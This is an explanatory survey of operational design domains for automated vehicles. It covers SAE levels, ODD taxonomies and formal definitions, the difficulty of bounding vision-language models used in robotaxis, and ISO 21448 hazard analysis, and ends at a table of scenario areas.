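# Operational design domains for foundation models in autonomous vehicles

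## Operational design domains and the general models now entering cars

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to function. It usually covers road types, geographic area, speed range, weather and time of day. Engineers design their tests around the ODD, authorities refer to it when they approve a vehicle, and the vehicle's software checks current conditions against it to determine whether automated driving may start or must end.

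The concept of an operational design domain developed alongside software that used separate networks for narrow tasks, such as finding pedestrians or reading traffic lights. In the last few years, manufacturers have begun to add large general models, which developers trained first on text and images from the web and then on driving data.

### The driving task and the levels of automation

Much of the vocabulary comes from J3016, a taxonomy that SAE International, a society of engineers, first issued in 2014. The 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, separates the strategic side of a journey, such as choosing a destination, from the driving task. That task consists of steering, accelerating and braking, watching the surroundings, classifying what is there and responding to it, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others with lights, horn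 or gestures. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform this whole task, without a human driver, while the system is engaged. Adaptive cruise control performs only part of the task, so it is not an ADS.

The SAE levels describe how a system and a person divide the work.

| Level | The system | The person | Limited to an ODD? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns or intervenes for a moment | Drives | No |
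| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises | Yes |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and supervises | Yes |
| 3 | Performs the whole driving task | Takes over on request or after an evident malfunction | Yes |
| 4 | Performs the whole task and brings the car to safety by itself | Has no duty to drive | Yes |
| 5 | As Level 4, wherever a typical human could drive | Has no duty to drive | No |

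A driving automation level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car may offer Level 2 on city streets and Level 3 in a motorway jam. The level also reflects the role the designers assigned to the person at the wheel, so someone who stops watching the road while using Level 1 cruise control is still the driver.

The September 2026 edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* gives the levels plainer short descriptions, and those for Levels 3 and 4 both begin "automated driving under defined conditions". It also includes a reminder that it is a taxonomy and not a safety standard. It defines terms but does not specify how much proof a manufacturer needs before claiming an operational design domain.

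### What an ODD contains, and what happens at its edge

In the 2021 edition, SAE International defines an ODD as the conditions that engineers had in mind when they designed a system, or one of its features, to work. These conditions include restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent. One example is a vehicle that operates only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. Another is a driverless truck that collects parts at a sea port and carries them by day along one prescribed route to a distribution centre 30 miles away.

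Each feature has exactly one ODD, however many variables it includes. All of those variables must meet their criteria at the same time for the feature to work as designed, but meeting them does not guarantee that it will.

The manufacturer sets the boundary of the ODD and can keep it narrow for reasons beyond technical limits. SAE International notes that expected revenue and risk management can also shape it. Riders see the geographical limits most clearly. Domonoske and Schmitz (2026) reported in *Are robotaxis finally here?* that fully driverless cars for hire had arrived by August 2026, but only in some cities. An ODD does not describe the conditions a vehicle will actually meet where it is deployed, such as the local climate and traffic. Those conditions form the vehicle's target operational domain, which for a Chicago taxi includes snow, whether or not the taxi was designed for it.

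A hypothetical robotaxi is designed for Level 4 driving on mapped streets in one city, at up to 70 km/h, by day and night, in dry weather or light rain, with visibility of at least 150 metres. If fog reduces visibility to 80 metres, the conditions no longer match the ODD, which is called a domain exit.

1. The ADS has to detect the change, from its own sensors or from a weather feed. A street outside the permitted area is easy to avoid, because the route planner can exclude it before the trip. Fog arrives in the middle of one.
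2. The ADS has to determine whether the change calls for a response. SAE International allows for brief lapses, and gives the case of a motorway feature that requires visible lane lines but bridges a short faded stretch with its map and the vehicle ahead. When the lines fade for longer, the feature asks the person to take over.
3. If the fog persists, the ADS performs what the taxonomy calls the fallback. The taxi may have to drive for a short time outside its ODD in order to do so, perhaps at reduced speed.
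4. The taxi reaches a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state for a vehicle that cannot continue its trip. It may stop in its lane, though a stop out of the flow of traffic is better, and some designs return the vehicle to a depot.

At the third step, a Level 3 car would instead alert the person behind the wheel and keep driving for at least several seconds while that person took over.

Suppose instead that the air stays clear, and the same taxi, on a mapped street, meets a police officer waving traffic around a collision and across the centre line. Every condition on the list still holds, so the taxi has not left its domain, but its software may have no adequate response. The established remedy is to have a person assist remotely. In one of SAE International's examples, a vehicle stops for an object in its lane, and a remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag,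 and instructs the vehicle to proceed. Manufacturers now want a general model on board to do some of that interpreting.

### How a general model differs from a detector

Autonomous vehicles conventionally use a detector to recognise things on the road. To build one, people draw boxes around the cars, cyclists and signs in thousands of road images and give each box a label from a fixed list. Training then adjusts a neural network until its boxes and labels match theirs. The finished detector can output only the classes on that list, which makes it convenient for safety engineers to test. They can hold back some of the images from training, count how many pedestrians the detector misses at night or in rain, and state the range of inputs over which tests have shown it to perform, called its component domain. If a robotaxi's ODD includes night driving but engineers tested the detector only by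 day, the ODD extends beyond the detector's component domain.

A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. A vision-language model (VLM) is a foundation model that takes images and text and produces text. Its training data are mostly writing and captioned pictures from the web, and much of the training consists of predicting the next fragment of text. Developers can then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of driving examples.

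A slide in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, by Vincent Vanhoucke of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, shows the difference. A user asks a VLM whether parking is allowed at a particular spot on a Wednesday at 4 pm, and the model answers that the car may stay for up to an hour. A detector would have returned a box labeled "parking sign". The VLM had to combine the sign's text with a day and time that appeared only in the question.

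One good answer on a slide does not establish an error rate, which is hard to define here. The input now includes a question, so testers have to vary its wording as well as the weather, and there is no fixed list of outputs to score. Because the training data is largely unrelated to driving, engineers cannot use an inventory of it to determine which driving scenes the model has effectively been trained for. A VLM still has a component domain in principle, but its developers cannot infer the limits of that domain from a dataset, as they roughly can for a detector.

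A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and text and outputs a trajectory or control commands, often with a written explanation. EMMA, a research model from Waymo, is close to this pattern. Hwang (2025) explains in *Waymo's EMMA* that the team adapted Google's general model Gemini to turn camera images and navigation instructions into a planned path. Vanhoucke lists the inputs as images, a high-level command such as "turn left", and the car's own recent motion written out as text. The output is a series of future waypoints.

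EMMA is also an end-to-end system, in which one learned model covers everything from sensor data to the driving decision. End-to-end designs and web-scale models often appear together, and *Recent Advances in Autonomous Driving Safety* (Wang, Li and Zhao, 2026) traces a path from modular pipelines through end-to-end systems to VLAs. But a company can also train an end-to-end system purely on recordings of driving, without building on a web-scale model.

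### Three places for a general model

How much it matters that nobody can draw the edge of the model's competence depends on where the model sits.

**An off-board tool** does not run in the car. Engineers use it to label recordings, search them for rare events, generate or judge test scenes, or train the smaller network that does run on board. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes "teacher" models used to train "student" models, which save computing power in the vehicle, and an AI critic that reviews driving on the road and in simulation for undesirable behaviour. Off-board mistakes can still affect driving, because a critic can miss behaviour that needs correcting and a student network can inherit its teacher's errors. But engineers have days to find such mistakes, and whatever they release still goes through the usual tests.

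A VLM can serve as **an on-board adviser**, interpreting hard scenes while a planner computes the path. Waymo describes its own VLM, trained using Gemini, in this role. The VLM supplies "hints" about the meaning of a scene, such as an officer's hand signals at a collision. Waymo says a VLM cannot react fast enough to control the car from moment to moment and, by itself, judges positions and distances too poorly. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) therefore describes pairing the VLM with a faster encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data.

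The word "hint" understates how closely the VLM is tied to the planner, because it suggests a sentence the planner could ignore. Slides from Waymo in 2026 show embeddings, the numerical vectors inside a network, passing from both the encoder and the VLM into a decoder that produces the driving actions. An engineer can't read a vector and judge it wrong, as they could with a sentence, and its influence on the path is hard to isolate. The VLM therefore needs a bound of some kind, at least an account of when its output deserves weight.

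**A trajectory model** outputs the path itself. A person has no time to check that path, and any error in it becomes the vehicle's motion unless a separate component rejects the path. The model's component domain therefore has to cover the entire ODD, in every combination of listed conditions. An adviser, by contrast, may give a wrong answer or none in some conditions without causing harm, if the planner copes without it. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argued against relying on one trajectory model in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). He said that even the best models "still hallucinate" and that a machine in the physical world has no refresh button. Waymo competes with the companies his remark was aimed at, and he gave no failure rate. Even so, the fewer the components between a model and the wheels, the more the car's safety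 depends on knowing where that model works. Waymo puts an independent validation layer between its proposed paths and the wheels.

Waymo's Ojai vehicles now carry Gemini, a general model, as a cabin assistant that can adjust the music or temperature and pass on a request to pull over. According to Gangwar (2026), in *Waymo's self-driving cars get Gemini integration*, the assistant cannot control the vehicle's movement or route and has no access to real-time driving data. It therefore needs no ODD in the sense used here, and its presence in a car is not evidence that a general model drives the car.

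### Who uses them, as of late 2026

Waymo has the clearest example of a vision-language model (VLM) in operation at Level 4. The company describes the VLM as a working part of its system, in the role of adviser. By August 2026, Waymo had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, but that total covers the whole system over many years and software versions, so it is not a test record for the VLM.

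General models have reached private buyers at Level 2, where a person supervises. In 2024, the Chinese maker Li Auto began sending its customers a driver-assistance system that pairs a fast end-to-end network with a slower VLM for complicated scenes. The arrangement is much like Waymo's, but a driver is responsible throughout. Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), also Level 2, which it has described as an end-to-end network since version 12 in early 2024. The system is widely used and appears in accident reports. In October, Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, covered the death of a pedestrian struck on a Californian interstate by a Tesla reportedly in that mode. This survey includes Tesla because one learned model outputs the path, although end-to-end design alone does not establish that the model began as a general one.

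Wayve, a London company, tested a vision-language-action model called LINGO-2 on public roads in 2024. The model drove the car and commented on its driving in text, with a safety driver on board. In April 2025, Nissan announced that it would use Wayve's software in its driver-assistance system from fiscal year 2027. Drivers would have to supervise that system too.

The chip maker Nvidia sells driving software to car companies and robotaxi operators. Its Alpamayo family of driving models reasons in text. In January 2026, Nvidia named the Mercedes-Benz CLA as the first car to carry its full driving software. Walford (2026) reported in the November *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that Mercedes-Benz is opening its point-to-point assistance, MB.Drive Assist Pro, to early users in some Californian cities in December 2026. The product is driver assistance, so the driver stays in charge.

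The largest Alpamayo order so far has only been announced. In October 2026 the ride-hailing company Bolt chose the Alpamayo Stack for at least 25,000 autonomous vehicles from the American maker Lucid. Lambert (2026) reports in *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software* that the first cars will go to Madrid in 2027 to collect data, initially without riders, and that this step still needs regulatory approval. Nvidia describes the stack as "reasoning AI" together with classical perception and planning, so the general model would not drive these cars alone either.

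In supervised products, the driver is supposed to notice when the software meets a situation it can't handle. A driverless taxi has nobody in that role, so it depends more on its ODD to keep it out of such situations. Waymo values its VLM because it helps in situations "far outside its standard training data", and other makers are interested in models that reason for much the same reason. An ODD can limit such a model to certain streets, below a certain speed and out of the fog. But manufacturers installed the model to handle scenes like the officer at the collision, which was on a permitted street in clear weather and which no entry in the ODD describes. It is unclear whether a list of conditions known in advance can bound a component meant to handle conditions nobody listed.

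## How an operational domain is specified, and what a general model adds

When a city licenses a robotaxi for "light rain", the city, the manufacturer and the test laboratory need to mean the same thing by those words. Standards bodies have therefore written common vocabularies for ODDs. The British Standards Institution (BSI) issued an early one, PAS 1883, in August 2020. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, by its technical author, Khastgir (2020), divides a vehicle's operating conditions into three branches. Scenery is everything that does not move, such as roads, junctions, signs and tunnels. Environmental conditions include weather, airborne particles, light and radio connectivity. Dynamic elements are the traffic and the automated vehicle itself, including its speed.

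The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2023) kept the same three branches in ISO 34503, which it wrote mainly for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. BSI withdrew its own taxonomy in March 2025, and its *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) is now a guide to using the ISO standard.

Each branch splits into attributes, many of which have measurable values. In the 2020 taxonomy, light rain means less than 2.5 mm an hour and heavy rain starts at 7.6 mm. Night is an illuminance below 1 lux, and day is above 2,000 lux. Rain varies over seconds and over tens of metres, so Khastgir requires anyone who sets a rain limit to state the period and area of the measurement, and warns that the rain falling on the car may be much heavier than the average. Snowfall is so hard to measure directly that its classes are based on how far a person can see.

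Allowing a category also allows everything below it in the hierarchy. A manufacturer that allows "roundabouts" without further restrictions has allowed all five listed types, from mini to double, with and without traffic lights. Shorter entries therefore require the vehicle to handle more situations.

### From a vocabulary to a published domain

Test software cannot reliably use an ODD written in ordinary prose, so ASAM, an association that standardises data formats for vehicle development, released OpenODD 1.0.0 in April 2025. OpenODD provides a data model with rules for including and excluding conditions (ASAM, 2025). Engineers can write an ODD as a spreadsheet or in YAML, a plain-text format for structured data, and convert between the two.

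Software can also check a machine-readable ODD for mistakes. In *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) wrote the ISO 34503 attributes as templates in Pkl, a configuration language from Apple. Their example template accepts only lane widths between 2.7 and 3.2 metres, and it has no default for which side of the road traffic drives on, so an engineer has to choose one. Engineers still need to test whether the vehicle can stay within a 2.7-metre lane, because these checks cover only the specification.

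The 2020 taxonomy includes a complete domain with real numbers, which the Capri project used for an off-road trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. The vehicles could operate only in space shared with pedestrians, in wind of up to 15 m/s and rain of up to 10 mm an hour. Ice, floods, potholes and ruts were all outside the domain. The project wrote the domain both as a checklist and as a series of sentences, and the two versions differ. The checklist permits snow and standing water in "small depths only", while the sentence about road surfaces permits both without restricting depth. An engineer who worked from that sentence would accept water that the checklist rules out. The checklist also does not specify a maximum depth.

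Companies usually publish less detail. Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment (VSSA)* (2026) lists the kinds of constraint that define its robotaxis' ODD, including roadway type, speed, lighting, weather, intersection type and temporary lanes, but gives no numerical limits for them. Motional remotely monitors its driverless vehicles for compliance, and either the vehicle or a remote agent can begin a safe stop when something outside the ODD appears. The company may well have a detailed internal specification, but a Las Vegas resident could not tell from the published text whether a given street on a given night is inside the domain.

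### The domain as a set

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, restates the idea in the language of sets. Every attribute becomes an axis with its own range of values D. The operational domain is the space of all combinations:

OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

An ODD specification is a list of statements about the attributes, joined by "and". The ODD is then the set of all points in the space at which every statement is true:

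ODD = {x ∈ OD : every statement in the specification holds at x}

Shakeri's example defines the ODD with three statements: the road is a motorway, no pedestrian is present, and the speed is at most 60 km/h. A car doing 50 km/h on a motorway with no pedestrians is at the point (motorway, no pedestrian, 50), which is inside the ODD. If someone climbs over the barrier, the point changes to (motorway, pedestrian, 50) and the car is outside its ODD, although nothing else has changed. Monitoring the domain during a drive means repeatedly checking the statements against the current values. Shakeri leaves open how the vehicle should measure those values and allow for measurement error.

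The standards' phrase "ODD taxonomy" is a misnomer because the taxonomy describes the whole space of operating conditions, which is common to all vehicles, while an ODD is a region of that space that one manufacturer marks out for one system. That region changes when engineers change the sensors.

The target operational domain is a second set in the same space as the ODD. ISO describes it in one passage as often a superset of the ODD, but in another expects the ODD to be the superset. In practice, the two usually overlap only partly. The Chicago taxi's target domain includes snow, which its ODD may exclude, and its ODD may include mountain tunnels, which Chicago lacks.

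The mountain tunnels are harmless. The danger lies in the part of the target domain T outside the ODD, written T \ ODD. If p is the share of driving time in which conditions fall in that part, the expected harm per hour is

(1 − p) × h_in + p × h_out

where h_in and h_out are the average harm per hour inside and outside the ODD. A manufacturer that raises its visibility limit from 150 to 200 metres moves some foggy hours from the first term to the second, but the city has as much fog as before. The change helps only if stopping in fog is safer than driving through it, or if the operator suspends the service before the fog arrives and so shrinks the target domain itself. For this reason ISO calls for additional risk mitigation wherever the target domain is the larger set.

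### Dimensions nobody listed

A specification rarely mentions every attribute, so engineers need a convention for the ones it leaves out. Under what Shakeri calls the permissive assumption, a specification that does not mention smoke allows any amount of it. Skoglund and colleagues use the restrictive convention, under which the ODD contains only what is explicitly listed. Both conventions work only for attributes that somebody has named, although the restrictive one looks safer. Taken literally, a restrictive ODD would exclude every real street, because every street has some unlisted property.

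Let w be a real situation in all its detail, and let π(w) be its list of attribute values. Two situations w₁ and w₂ can have the same list, π(w₁) = π(w₂), even though the vehicle handles only one of them safely. No boundary in the space of listed attributes can separate them, so the engineers have to add an attribute that distinguishes them or exclude both.

Koopman and Fratrik (2019) argued in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* that validation has to consider far more than where a vehicle may drive. They listed the factors they had found relevant, but conceded that "any such list is unlikely to be complete". The University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment* summarises their proposals for the ODD, which include terrain, weather, infrastructure, traffic laws, social norms, how recent the map data are, and how often rare but expected events occur,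 such as a police traffic stop.

Koopman and Fratrik also list objects and events. The objects include construction crews, street festivals, funeral processions and people who are exempt from the usual rules. The events include civilians directing traffic. So they anticipated situations like the officer waving traffic across the centre line, but classed them as events the vehicle must respond to rather than as part of the ODD.

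ISO similarly separates the ODD, which describes conditions, from test scenarios, which add what people and vehicles do in them. Gestures arguably belong in scenarios, so leaving them out of the ODD is adequate for testing. During a drive, however, the vehicle checks current conditions against its ODD and has no equivalent boundary for behaviour. ISO also accepts that in practice an ODD definition "will not be exhaustive enough to cover all attributes or occurrences" where the vehicle operates.

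### A flagger and a handwritten sign

Suppose that the robotaxi designed for one city's mapped streets may also drive through road works at night, and that a VLM advises its planner there. One night a water main has burst. A man in a reflective jacket stands in the road under a work lamp, and a board leaning on a cone reads, in marker pen, "DETOUR, residents straight on". An ODD entry that covers the scene, in the sentence format and with the attributes of the 2020 taxonomy, could run as follows:

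- For zones, we allow [the geo-fenced city area].
- For drivable area type, we allow [distributor roads, minor roads].
- For drivable area signs, we allow [regulatory, warning, information], both [full-time] and [temporary].
- For drivable area edge, we allow [line markers, temporary line markers, cones].
- For temporary road structures, we allow [road works, construction site detours, road signage].
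- For illumination, we allow [day, night with artificial illumination].
- For rainfall, we allow [less than 2.5 mm/h].
- For visibility, we allow [at least 150 m].
- For traffic agents, we allow [vehicles, vulnerable road users].
- For subject vehicle speed, we allow [up to 70 km/h].
- Exception: in [road works], we allow subject vehicle speed [up to 30 km/h].

The scene at the burst main satisfies every condition in the ODD entry, so the taxi is inside its ODD. But the entry omits most of the information the taxi needs to drive correctly.

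| Fact at the road works | Nearest attribute | What the attribute omits |
|---|---|---|
| The board sends through traffic one way and residents another | Temporary information sign | The wording, and whether a taxi carrying a resident counts as one |
| Marker pen, partly in shadow | Temporary information sign | Legibility and language |
| The man holds up one palm and beckons with the other hand | Vulnerable road user | The gesture, and which driver it addresses |
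| He works for the water company, or he is a neighbour helping out | None for people | Whether drivers must obey him |
| He beckons the taxi past the board | None | Which instruction prevails |

The taxonomy groups the flagger with pedestrians and cyclists, as someone the car must avoid hitting. It has an attribute for "special vehicles" such as ambulances and police cars, but none for a person's authority. Khastgir notes that temporary emergency signs may "obstruct or impact normal driving", which treats the board as an object in the road, although for the taxi it is mainly a message.

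Both standards allow users to add attributes, so the manufacturer could add "person directing traffic: yes or no" and "sign: printed or handwritten". Some attributes are easy to add and useful, but others give no independent protection against the VLM's misreadings because the VLM itself has to supply their values. To decide whether the man has authority to direct traffic, the taxi relies on the VLM to interpret his clothing, his behaviour and the scene around him. If the VLM mistakes a neighbour for a flagger, the domain check receives the wrong value and passes.

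The taxi could instead get the value from an off-board source, which the taxonomy allows. For example, a road authority could send it a list of current works with the detours it has approved. The list would cover many planned closures, but not one caused by a water main that burst ten minutes ago.

### A domain for the learned component

The ODD described so far applies to the whole vehicle. Aviation engineers also give each machine-learning component its own domain. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) start from the conditions in which the aircraft must work and assign a portion of them to each layer of the design, down to the learned model. They call each portion an ODD. Here, "component domain" refers to the model's portion, to distinguish it from the vehicle's ODD.

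Their example is an aircraft's flight envelope, the permitted combinations of altitude and speed. A learned component handles take-off, and the engineers specify speeds from 0 to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The data contain too few take-offs from airports below sea level to train on, so the engineers raise the model's own lower limit to 0 feet. A take-off at −500 feet is then inside the component's domain but outside the model's, so something other than the model must handle it. The engineers later learn that heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 on take-off. Either the design excludes such aircraft, or the specification lacked a requirement and the limit should have been nearer Mach 0.5.

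Kaakai and colleagues also classify the data a component may receive. Outliers fall outside the component's domain. Edge cases lie on its boundary, with exactly one parameter at an extreme value. "Novelty" refers to data that seem to belong inside the domain, but that a better description, with at least one more parameter, would have placed outside. The handwritten board is plausibly an example, because it matches a temporary sign at night on every listed attribute, yet the model may still be unable to handle it.

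The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants developers to define a domain for each such component and to use it when they select and prepare training data. Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations*, found that EASA prescribes no format for these domains and built a table format based on ISO 34503. A central step is to translate conditions around the aircraft into what the component perceives. Werner tried the method on an open-source system that warns of collisions between aircraft. The task suits the method because an earlier domain for the same use consists of six numbers, such as the other aircraft's distance, speed and heading.

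For cars, the conditions in an ODD need to be linked to camera images. In *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, Rabe proposes writing the ODD as a set of scenarios and assigning to each scenario the recorded data that show it. Developers can then check whether each scenario has enough data and whether the dataset as a whole represents the ODD without bias. They can also see which scenarios lack data and decide what to record next. Rabe has not yet done the planned evaluation on standard driving datasets, so the effect on a trained detector's performance is unknown.

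### Why the method fails for a foundation model

These methods assume that a developer can compare the training data with the domain description. This is laborious but possible for a detector. But a car maker that adapts another company's foundation model may never see the original training data. It knows the driving examples it added during fine-tuning, which are a small part of the data the model was trained on.

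Full access to the web data would be of limited help. Suppose the car maker searches it and finds 40 photographs of handwritten detour signs at night. The model may have learned to read such signs mostly from millions of pages of handwriting, shop notices and written directions, so the presence or absence of those photographs would not show whether it can read them. Their absence, unlike the absence of take-offs below sea level, would therefore be no reason to move the limit.

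Language, whether in the question or on a sign in the image, is also hard to treat as an attribute, because wordings can't be ordered on a scale. Engineers can test a system in rainfall of 1, 2 and 3 mm an hour, but testing it on "Is the road closed?" gives only weak evidence of how it will handle "May I continue?".

Heidy Khlaaf, then at the security company Trail of Bits, nonetheless proposed using ODDs for general AI systems well beyond cars in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023). Khlaaf argued that nobody can assess the safety of a general model in the abstract, because the hazards depend on where and how people use it. Khlaaf therefore recommended that assessors first define an ODD for a particular use, and only then identify hazards and judge the evidence.

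The proposal corrects the habit of treating a model's score on broad benchmarks as evidence that it is safe for any purpose. But it is hard to apply to a chatbot that millions of people use for their own purposes. A developer would have to write thousands of ODDs, or one so wide that it excludes almost nothing, and could not stop users from going outside it. Developers may also not know which variations to describe. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, observe that descriptions of operating domains depend on human understanding of what varies, and that developers then use these descriptions to shape data collection and testing. People have long experience of how rain and darkness affect driving, but much less of what makes a language model perform badly, so a domain description could omit the variations that matter most, and the tests would omit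 them too.

Part of this problem does not arise in a car, because the manufacturer decides which cameras feed the VLM, when the software queries it and which questions it receives. The manufacturer can therefore enforce a narrow use in a way that a chatbot's developer cannot, but the missing axes remain a problem.

### Three ways to bound the model

**Bounding by inputs** is the traditional approach. The manufacturer allows the VLM to advise only at certain light levels, in little rain and within a certain distance of the sign. Ordinary sensors can measure most of these conditions without the VLM, which avoids the circle described above. These limits are useful because a model cannot interpret a sign that isn't visible, and experiments can show roughly how much noise or blur it tolerates. But they do not restrict what the sign says or address whether the flagger has authority. The manufacturer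 could also exclude road works altogether, but the VLM would then be unavailable in the situations for which it was installed.

**Bounding by questions and outputs** restricts which questions the software may send to the model and which outputs it accepts. At the burst main, the software would send the VLM one fixed question about what the person in the road is instructing this vehicle to do, and accept only "stop", "proceed", "take the detour" or "cannot tell". If the output were "cannot tell", the taxi would wait and contact a remote assistant. The fixed question and four possible outputs restore much of the detector's ease of testing, because engineers can count how often the model outputs "proceed" when the flagger means "stop".

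The restriction applies only to the form of the answer, so the model can still output "proceed" when that is wrong. A confident model may also rarely choose "cannot tell". The board's text still enters through the camera, so fixing the question does not fix all the language the model processes. The method also requires output that people can read. In a design like Waymo's, the VLM passes numerical vectors to the component that plans the path, so there is no list of four answers to enforce.

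**Bounding by measured performance** defines the domain from results. Skoglund and colleagues mention an approach by Lee and others that limits an ODD to geographic regions where statistics show acceptable risk. For a VLM, the component domain would be the conditions in which tests have shown the rate of dangerous errors to be below a chosen limit. Because this method does not depend on what the training data contained, it is the only one of the three that directly addresses the car maker's ignorance of that data.

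It also takes many trials. If the true error rate is e, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ. To conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent, engineers need 299 independent trials without a dangerous error, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. For a rate below one in a thousand, they need 2,995. Even the 1 per cent limit is loose, since a fleet that met 1,000 flaggers a night could misread ten of them. Each set of conditions for which the manufacturer wants a separate claim needs its own trials.

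The trials must also resemble real street conditions. Staging 300 scenes with the same two actors and one felt-tip pen does not provide 300 independent tests of flaggers and handwriting. Test designers have to choose what to vary, so the problem of unlisted dimensions also applies to test design. Updating the model weakens the evidence too, because new weights may produce different errors on the same scenes.

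For an adviser such as the taxi's VLM, a sensible design would use all three methods. The case for using the model has to rest mainly on measured performance, since the other two methods don't show that an answer is right. Fixed questions and answers let engineers count errors, and input limits prevent the taxi from consulting the model in darkness or rain if it hasn't been tested in those conditions. Restricting outputs helps much less for a trajectory model. Engineers can reject a path that leaves the road or brakes too hard, but both checks would accept a smooth path past a flagger who has signalled "stop".

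## ISO 21448: tracing hazards to triggering conditions

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, covers functional safety, which concerns hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems. It assumes that the function itself would be safe if nothing broke. At the burst water main, the VLM may output "proceed" when the man in the road means "stop", even if the camera delivers a sharp picture and the processor runs without error.

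ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), covers hazards that functional insufficiencies can lead to. These insufficiencies are gaps in the specification or limits in performance. Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) is the absence of unreasonable risk from them. The standard applies to emergency interventions such as automatic braking and to driving automation from Level 1 to Level 5.

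ISO 21448 explicitly lists the insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms among its subjects, so a VLM that influences the driving is within its scope. *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues, 2026) argues that driving features that use VLMs fall outside such standards because the standards give little concrete guidance on how to verify them. The complaint about guidance is fair, but a lack of guidance does not put these features outside the scope of ISO 21448.

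The two standards divide sensor problems by cause. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) places a photodetector's loss of sensitivity under ISO 26262 and signal scattering by airborne droplets or dust under ISO 21448. Some cases involve both, such as a cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside.

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 also select hazards differently. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily someone could control it. Together, these ratings give an integrity level from A to D or, for the lowest risks, the label "quality management" (QM). Under ISO 21448, engineers ignore frequency at this stage and drop a hazard only if it is harmless or generally controllable.

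*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this can matter, using a Level 2 feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads. If the perception software wrongly concludes that the car is inside its ODD, the feature may switch on where the driver needs to steer. The functional safety analysis labeled this hazard QM because the driver remains responsible. The SOTIF analysis found that severe injuries were possible and that drivers could normally, but not always, keep control, so the hazard needed more work. Abbaspour and colleagues traced it to a possible learning problem in the perception software and added a requirement for diverse sensing to confirm the car's location. They assumed, without measuring it, that the remaining risk was too high, so the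 example illustrates the method but not the size of the danger. A company that relied on ISO 26262 alone could likewise exempt a VLM in a driver-assistance product from scrutiny because the driver remains responsible.

### The process from specification to field monitoring

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises the standard clause by clause. For the robotaxi with a VLM adviser, the work would proceed as follows.

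1. Engineers specify the function. They describe what the taxi should do at road works, its ODD, its sensors, the VLM's role and the limits they already know of.
2. They identify hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle, such as entering a closed section of road or braking hard for no reason. This analysis extends beyond the ODD. They also set acceptance criteria, which state how much risk may remain.
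3. They look for functional insufficiencies that could produce that behaviour, and for triggering conditions that would activate them.
4. If the risk is too high, they modify the function. They can improve a component, restrict when the function may operate or hand control to a person. The new design goes back to the first step.
5. Once the design looks acceptable, they plan the tests and evaluate the known hazardous scenarios, first for sensing, planning and actuation separately and then for the complete vehicle.
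6. They search for unknown hazardous scenarios, for example through exploratory driving on public roads and long-term fleet tests.
7. They review the evidence and decide whether to recommend release. After release they monitor the fleet, partly to check whether their estimate of the remaining risk was right.

An acceptance criterion can come from accident statistics. In the standard's example for automatic emergency braking, unintended braking must be no more likely than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. Engineers estimate the average distance B between such collisions as

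B = M / A

where M is the distance that all vehicles travel in a year and A is the number of rear-end collisions in that year. If drivers in some country covered 500 billion km and had 250,000 rear-end collisions, B would be 2 million km. Engineers can add a safety factor, and then convert the criterion into a validation target, the pass mark for a particular test, which for highly automated driving can require an impractical amount of driving.

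For the taxi at the burst main, a comparable criterion would be a rate of collisions at road works. Most misread gestures do not end in a collision, so to convert that rate into a permitted error rate for the VLM, the engineers would have to estimate how often the planner catches the mistake and how often somebody is in the taxi's path when it does not.

### The four scenario areas

ISO sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether the engineers know of them and whether the vehicle would behave hazardously in them.

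| Area | Scenarios | Example for the taxi | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | A printed detour sign that the taxi has handled in tests | Enlarge this area |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | A gesture that the VLM has misread in simulation | Modify or restrict the function until the remaining risk is acceptable |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | A combination of sign and gesture that nobody thought to test | Discover as many as possible and show that the rest carry little risk |
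| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | An unfamiliar scene that the taxi would handle well | Add to Area 1 when discovered |

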